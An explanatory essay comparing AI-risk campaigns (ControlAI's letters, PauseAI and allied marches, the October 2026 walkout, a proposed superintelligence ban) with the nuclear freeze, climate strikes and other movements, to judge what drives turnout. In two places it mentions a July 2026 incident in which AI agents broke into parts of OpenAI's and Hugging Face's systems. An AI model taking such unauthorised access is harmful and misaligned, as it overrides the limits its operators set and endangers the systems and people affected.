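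By then the movement was much weaker. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* (2007) describes the New York rally as its high point, after which protest steadily receded. The International Disarmament Institute blames the decline on internal problems and Reagan's re-election in 1984.

The movement against nuclear weapons eventually gained a consumer action in 1986, when Infact, the group behind the 1977 Nestlé boycott, called for a boycott of General Electric, which made light bulbs and fridges as well as parts for nuclear weapons. The boycott ended in 1993 after the company had sold its aerospace business, though the end of the Cold War had already made the defence industry less attractive. The boycott began four years after the huge rally of 1982, so it can't have helped to draw that crowd.

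### Letters and legislation on AI

The AI campaigns have concentrated on letters. In its report on 2025, ControlAI counts more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers from more than 30,000 people, an average of about five each. It later reported that people had sent over 195,000 messages asking American officials to support a ban on superintelligence. The two totals probably overlap, and both are the campaign's own counts.

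ControlAI also has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum. Subscribing is a very loose form of membership. If everyone who wrote to a lawmaker in 2025 was on the list, about one subscriber in seven wrote. The Freeze's petition had about 75 times as many signatures as ControlAI had letter-writers, though signing a petition is easier than writing a letter.

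The letters themselves seem to have persuaded few politicians. The same analysis estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers directly won only about five to ten parliamentary supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The estimate is credible because the analysis is otherwise very favourable to ControlAI and recommends funding its work.

Meetings with lawmakers worked far better than emails. ControlAI says that more than 110 British lawmakers have supported its campaign, and that about half of those it briefs go on to do so. Some may have agreed to meet because constituents had emailed them, so counting only the lawmakers persuaded directly by emails may understate what the emails achieved. Even so, a small professional staff probably did much more of the persuading than the public did.

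The campaigns can document some results in Parliament. ControlAI counts two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026, members of several parties in the House of Commons proposed amending a government bill to create binding powers to deal with catastrophic AI risk. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* credits ControlAI with leading the effort. The Commons had not considered the amendment when the analysis appeared.

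In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill very close to what ControlAI's supporters had asked for. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, similar to the existing penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

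The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, and that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The letters may have helped build support for the bill, but by then the heads of the AI companies were themselves asking for regulation, and likely presidential candidates were competing to show that they took AI seriously. Nobody has separated the effect of the letters from these other pressures.

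### The size of AI protests

PauseAI began protesting in May 2023, including outside Microsoft's offices in Brussels. That October, an organiser's post, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, invited people to join PauseAI protests planned in seven locations in six countries. The movement's largest protest up to then took place in London on 28 February 2026. PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300 people, while Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported an estimated 300 at the peak. Pull the Plug, a new British group that helped organise the protest, counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards.

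In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer for the climate group describes marching through London with "thousands" of others. That figure is almost certainly too high, since even the organisers claimed only hundreds.

Counts of the 11 July march in San Francisco also differ. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports about 400 people, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reports over 200. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reports nearly 200 at an earlier protest there in March, the same number the organiser posted online.

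| Date | Place | Reported size | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | London | 300 at the peak, 500 over the day | Transformer; the 500 is an organiser's count |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Futurism; also an organiser's count |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Over 200, or about 400 | Hindustan Times; Financial Express |
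| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Dozens | Africanews |
| 20 October 2026 | More than 50 US cities | No national total | UA.News, citing France 24 |

London's turnout grew roughly tenfold in eight months, but San Francisco's did not keep rising. Only dozens marched there on 17 September, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), although AI safety was widely covered in the news. That march was on a Thursday, whereas the July march was on a Saturday. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that hundreds joined another march in London after a July incident in which AI agents compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several marchers mentioned human extinction as their reason.

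The walkout on 20 October was much more widespread, taking place in more than 50 American cities, according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, which cites France 24. But individual events could be small. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports dozens of students at one campus. If 100 people had taken part in each of 50 cities, the total would have been only 5,000.

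The walkout's organiser, Irreplaceable, worked with nurses, climate groups and the Women's March, among others. *National Walkout to Freeze AI* presents the 1982 rally as the model and claims that Washington and Moscow "stepped back from the brink" afterwards. It omits that in 1983 the United States began deploying new nuclear missiles in Europe and relations with Moscow got even worse.

Extinction was only one of the protesters' concerns. In Colorado, organisers talked mostly about jobs, the environment and data centres, as Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reports. At OpenAI's headquarters, protesters asked Congress for regulation, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). A freeze would serve all of these causes, which may be why the coalition reached so many cities. But because people came for different reasons, the turnout can't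 measure how many will protest over catastrophic AI risk.

### The climate strikes of 2019

The climate movement shows how much larger a protest can be when people also have household actions to take. Greta Thunberg began her school strike alone in August 2018. Organisers claimed that about four million people joined a global strike on 20 September 2019, and that more than seven million took part over the following week. Crowd counts varied a lot. In New York, organisers claimed 250,000 people, while city officials estimated 60,000.

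Even the officials' figure is 150 times the highest count for the July 2026 march in San Francisco. In London, the climate organisers claimed 100,000 people, at least 200 times as many as joined the AI march in February 2026. These gaps are too large to be explained by organisers' exaggeration.

The climate strikers demanded action from governments, after schools and official guides had told people for decades to recycle and save energy. Household actions clearly did not prevent mass protest. Some experiments on policy support suggest that they may have reduced it, but nobody knows how many people would have marched if they had never been asked to take such actions.

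People also contacted their members of parliament about the climate. Friends of the Earth says almost 200,000 did so during the Big Ask, its campaign for a British climate law. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI reports a similar number of messages for the United States, but Britain has about a fifth of the population, and the Big Ask counted people rather than messages.

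The No Kings protests against Donald Trump were enormous, even though a household has no obvious way to restrain a president by changing its shopping. The organisers claimed five million participants in June 2025 and planned about 2,600 events for that October, according to GBH's *3 takeaways from Saturday's No Kings nationwide protests* (2025). The number of planned events was about 50 times the number of cities in the AI walkout.

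### Other differences between the movements

In these cases, whether a movement had a household action did not predict the size of its marches. Ozone had an easy household action and strict new laws, but no march on the scale of the Freeze's in 1982. Climate had household actions and huge marches. The Freeze and No Kings had huge marches without a household action, while AI campaigns have had small marches and no familiar household action.

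Awareness is a better candidate explanation. Almost everyone in 1982 knew that nuclear weapons could kill them, and many had practised hiding under a school desk. But most people in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys didn't think of AI when asked about human extinction. A campaign about AI risk has to explain the danger before it can ask people to march, and it probably loses most of its audience at that stage.

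Nuclear weapons had also already destroyed two cities, whereas advanced AI has not caused a catastrophe, and people may find it hard to imagine how it would. The ozone case shows that visible damage isn't always necessary, but changing a deodorant is much easier than giving up a Saturday. In July 2026 AI agents did break into Hugging Face's systems, and the October walkout reached more cities than any earlier AI protest. The timing suggests that incidents can bring people out, but a larger coalition can also do that.

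The Freeze also had older organisations to build on. Peace groups had campaigned against nuclear testing since the 1950s, and churches and trade unions already had members, meeting rooms and buses. PauseAI began in 2023 with none of these. AI campaigns are now drawing on other movements, including the climate movement. A co-founder of Extinction Rebellion helped start Pull the Plug, and the Sunrise Movement, an American climate group, joined the October walkout.

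How long each movement had been active explains less of the difference in turnout than one might expect. The Freeze went from the Massachusetts votes to the Central Park rally in less than two years, and Thunberg's strike took 13 months to attract millions. PauseAI had been protesting for well over two years when 300 people marched in London. But the two faster movements followed decades of public argument about bombs and emissions. Most people had not heard a serious argument about extinction from AI until around 2023, so a fair comparison might be with the anti-nuclear movement of the late 1940s or the climate movement of the early 1990s.

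For these reasons, the small size of AI protests is not evidence for the disengagement claim. A well-known household action might have made the protests larger, but so might greater awareness of AI risk or support from a few thousand churches.

The political character of the movement against AI risk doesn't support the claim that a lack of household actions leads people to politics. PauseAI's first protests in 2023 already called for an international summit, because its founders believed that only governments could stop the race between companies. They chose political demands before the public had a chance to look for household actions and find none. The people who then joined were mostly those who liked these demands or were at least willing to protest.

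A better comparison would follow the same movement before and after a household action appeared, and the spread of QuitGPT in early 2026 came fairly close. Organisers described the London march that February as the largest AI protest up to then, and the San Francisco march the following month as the largest in the United States. If giving up ChatGPT had satisfied people's urge to do something, AI protests should have shrunk. Futurism reports that members of QuitGPT joined the San Francisco march. But QuitGPT wasn't offering a remedy for extinction risk, and the Pentagon dispute was making people angry about AI at the same time. A few hundred marchers are also far too few to show what the other supporters did after cancelling.
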